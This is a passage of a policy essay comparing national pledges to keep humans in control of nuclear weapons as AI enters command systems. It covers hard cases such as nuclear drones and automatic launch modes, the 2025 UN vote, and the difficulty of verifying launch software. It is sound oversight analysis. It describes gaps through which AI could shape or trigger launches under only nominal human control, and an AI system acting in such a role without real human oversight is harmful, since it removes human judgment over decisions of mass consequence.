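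The United States and Russia both restated their positions in reports for the 2026 NPT Review Conference. The United States promises to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. It has dropped the earlier phrase "all actions critical to", which required a person for every critical action, so a single person somewhere in the process might now satisfy the promise. Russia promises, in an unofficial translation, that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, but this wording could cover every stage or hardly any.

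| Commitment | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638 | No | Assumed | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Probably | Probably, if nuclear weapons are "relevant" |
| Indian statements, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| US report, 2026 | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
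| Pakistan's own statement | No | Yes | No |
| 2024 blueprint, which Pakistan endorsed | Yes | Assumed | Yes |

The 2026 conference could have turned some of this into a shared text, but it ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). As of July, the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association.

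Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it would control them. North Korea's silence is more worrying, because a law it adopted in 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may well mean that officers would act on standing orders, rather than that a machine would launch the strike, but North Korea has not clarified this.

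### Four hard cases

No pledge clearly forbids a country from keeping a drone on patrol with a nuclear bomb that the drone can release only on an operator's signal. Wording about decisions does not apply because nobody has decided to use the bomb yet, and if an order comes, a person will carry it out.

The promises that come closest to forbidding the drone are about control of weapons rather than control of decisions. Britain's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and China's white paper calls for relevant weapons systems to be under human control. A drone that had lost its radio link would arguably be under nobody's control. But a British missile submarine can go weeks without being able to reply to London, and the British government evidently does not think this breaks its promise. It must therefore count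 a crew with standing instructions as political control. A government with a drone could claim that software with standing instructions is much the same, and it is unclear from the wording whether that would be right.

Aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons can fall under two different standards. Saalman notes that the United States applies "human control" to nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" to conventional force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets the conventional standard, which requires "appropriate levels" of judgment. An uncrewed B-21 would come under this looser standard on a conventional mission, but the stricter one would apply once someone loaded a nuclear bomb. The 2007 Minot flight showed that ground crews do not always know when they have loaded nuclear weapons.

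All the pledges allow a torpedo that dodges its pursuers, since a person orders the launch and the machine only steers. In the 2022 formula, "executing" must cover only actions up to about the moment of launch, so the pledge does not limit what the weapon does afterwards. Read literally, the formula would also cover steering, which is surely critical to executing a strike. But that reading would ban the guidance computer in every American, British and French ballistic missile, which the three governments cannot have intended.

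The US pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons leaves room for a weapon that picks its own target after launch. Under a 2012 Pentagon policy, a human is in the loop only if the weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. The US could close this gap by declaring that its nuclear pledge uses the term in the same sense. Without such a declaration, a government could argue that a person was in the loop because someone ordered the launch.

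Whether a system like Perimeter complies with the pledges about human decision-making depends on when the decision is made. If officers in a bunker have to judge the situation and act, as in Podvig's account, the system complies. If nobody has to act after the leader switches it on, as Korobushin described, the government could still argue that the leader made the decision by switching it on. A British prime minister similarly decides in advance, in a sealed letter. Both the Biden–Xi wording and the Russian wording allow this argument.

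Section 1638 is a surprisingly weak obstacle to Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which the president chooses responses in advance and algorithms determine when one of them applies. If missile crews still turned their keys, the execution of a presidential decision would involve positive human actions, and the scheme would arguably comply. The American pledges that also cover informing the president's decisions are a stronger obstacle, because a person would assess the attack only if the algorithms disagreed.

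The most likely of the four cases is a launch that a leader approves on a machine's advice. Every pledge about the decision to launch permits this. The pledges that also mention informing the decision require a person to be involved but set no standard for that involvement, so even the broadest pledge can be met by nominal control, such as an officer reading out the conclusion of a merged display. Pakistan's word "meaningful" would help if governments agreed on what it meant.

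American practice suggests that a promise of human control can leave a lot of room for AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission because they help to analyse vast streams of data. Two months later the United States renewed its pledge to keep a human in the loop for informing the president. The two statements need not conflict if analysts check what the software produces, but nobody outside the command can tell whether they do.

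AI can also process information before it enters the nuclear command network. Shanahan wants leaders to examine conventional sensors, intelligence systems and computer networks as well, including seemingly unrelated tools such as the image-recognition models in Project Maven. A government could keep AI out of its nuclear network and still give its leader an assessment that AI had largely written.

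### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico tried to get the General Assembly to adopt a common position in 2025. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demands human control and oversight over the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry orders to them. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". That is the clearest wording so far against a fully automatic Perimeter, because a system that worked out from its sensors that it was time to launch would be initiating the decision. It does little about drones and torpedoes, since it covers the command network and not the platforms or delivery vehicles. (Hruby and Miller had treated these as separate problems in 2021.)

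The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Seven governments that had separately promised human control, or soon would, declined to support a non-binding text in favour of it.

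Mexico had tried to make the text easy to accept. Its delegate told the committee that the text proposed no mechanism or new process and would cost nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). North Korea's delegate attacked parts of three other nuclear resolutions at the same meeting and did not mention AI.

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The three countries then repeated their 2022 pledge. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the other objections. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored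 differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-armed states mainly wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

That seems right about the Western vote, since the lack of a sentence about benefits is a weak reason for states to oppose a principle they have already accepted. A better version of the objection is that requiring human control over the whole communications system could, if read strictly, rule out software that picks the safest route for a message, which is one of the less risky uses of AI. Pakistan's complaint about scope is correct, whatever its motive, because armed drones create risks that the resolution doesn't address.

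Russia and the United States also resist wider rules on military AI. In 2024 Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The criticism is fair, though Russia's own term, "decisive role", is no clearer. In 2025 the US voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed 167 to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the first of their kind under UN auspices. The following autumn, the United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military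 "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

Countries without nuclear weapons have kept asking nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did so on 4 December 2026, at a meeting that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

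### Why software is hard to inspect

Even a perfectly worded pledge would be hard to verify. Arms control has mostly worked by counting large objects. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, let inspectors visit bases, count missiles and bombers, and use radiation detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. It expired in early 2026.

Inspectors cannot count or measure a launch program, and engineers can replace it in minutes, so an inspector who found an acceptable version could not rule out a different one an hour later. The host could let inspectors record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the program that changes if anyone alters the program. A matching fingerprint on the next visit would show that the program was the same, without revealing its contents. But it would not show what the program did, whether another computer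 could be used instead, or whether the program had an automatic mode that the leader could switch on in a crisis.

Inspectors would have to read or test the program to learn what it did. No government would let a rival do that, because the code could reveal targets, procedures and weaknesses. Full access might not be enough if the program included a model trained on data, since even its developers could not be sure how it would behave in untested situations.

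With hardware, partial inspection can be quite effective. Suppose a country has 40 bombers and has secretly rebuilt 4 of them for uncrewed nuclear missions, in a way that an inspector would recognise. (The figures are invented.) If inspectors examine 10 at random, the chance that they miss all 4 is:

(36 ÷ 40) × (35 ÷ 39) × … × (27 ÷ 31) ≈ 0.30

Inspectors would therefore have a 70 per cent chance of catching the violation in one visit, and about 91 per cent in two independent visits if the country changed nothing in between. Rebuilding aircraft takes long enough for that assumption to be reasonable. If the only difference were in the software, inspectors could examine all 40 bombers and still not know what software the aircraft would be running the next day.

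### Crews, data and reviews

A ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms would therefore be easier to check than a ban on autonomous launch software. An aircraft without a cockpit is easy to recognise, and nuclear weapons need guarded storage, which satellites can often spot. Governments could agree to keep such storage away from drone bases and to build drones without the equipment for carrying nuclear weapons. The second step has a precedent. The US Air Force altered its B-1 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could examine them under New START.

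An aircraft like the B-21 is harder to check, because having a cockpit doesn't prove that it needs a crew. A crewing rule would address this by requiring people aboard whenever a platform leaves its base with nuclear weapons. Inspectors could watch crews board for an exercise, but they could not watch every flight and could hardly follow a submarine. Still, such a rule would give a government's own officers something much more definite to obey, or to report breaches of, than a promise of "human control".

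Such a ban would also need to define "platform" carefully, because a cruise missile has no crew either, and no nuclear power will give up its missiles. Limiting the ban to vehicles meant to return would separate drones from missiles fairly well, since a drone needs some way to land. But it would miss a Poseidon that waited on the seabed for orders. A drafter could extend the ban to any vehicle that can wait for orders after launch, but that ability might exist only in its software, which brings back the original problem.

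Some countries would give up more than others under the ban. American generals already say they want people aboard nuclear bombers, so the ban would require little change to current US plans. A country that feared losing its whole arsenal in a first strike might see long patrols by cheap drones as its best protection, and might suspect that the ban was meant to preserve the advantage of states with good submarines. It could also object that publishing its crewing rules and bases would help an enemy plan an attack. These objections are serious, and an exchange of information that left out locations and timing would only partly answer them. But a nuclear drone that loses contact near a border also endangers the country that owns it.

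States could share some information without agreeing to any ban. Saalman found official statements on nuclear policy too vague and changeable to compare well, and suggests starting with the functions AI performs. American sources, for example, describe using AI for diagnostics and maintenance, and China may use it in systems such as early-warning radars. Two governments could tell each other whether AI helped to maintain bombers, combine sensor data or draft strike options, without sharing code. They could also declare whether they had an automatic launch mode. A false declaration might go undetected for years, but it would give intelligence agencies a specific claim to test, and a government caught lying would find it harder to blame a disagreement over definitions. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human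 control into operational safeguards.

A state can conduct a fail-safe review without foreign cooperation. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams thinks AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also observes that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A useful review would need both groups, with access to the nuclear network and the systems that feed information into it.

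A national review can find mistakes, and governments have their own reasons to want those found. It can do little to reassure a rival, because the government under review decides what to publish, and it will not restrain a leader who wants automatic retaliation. The American commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick carried out a review of this kind and made its recommendation in 1992. By 1997, the US Navy had locked away its submarine captains' launch keys.
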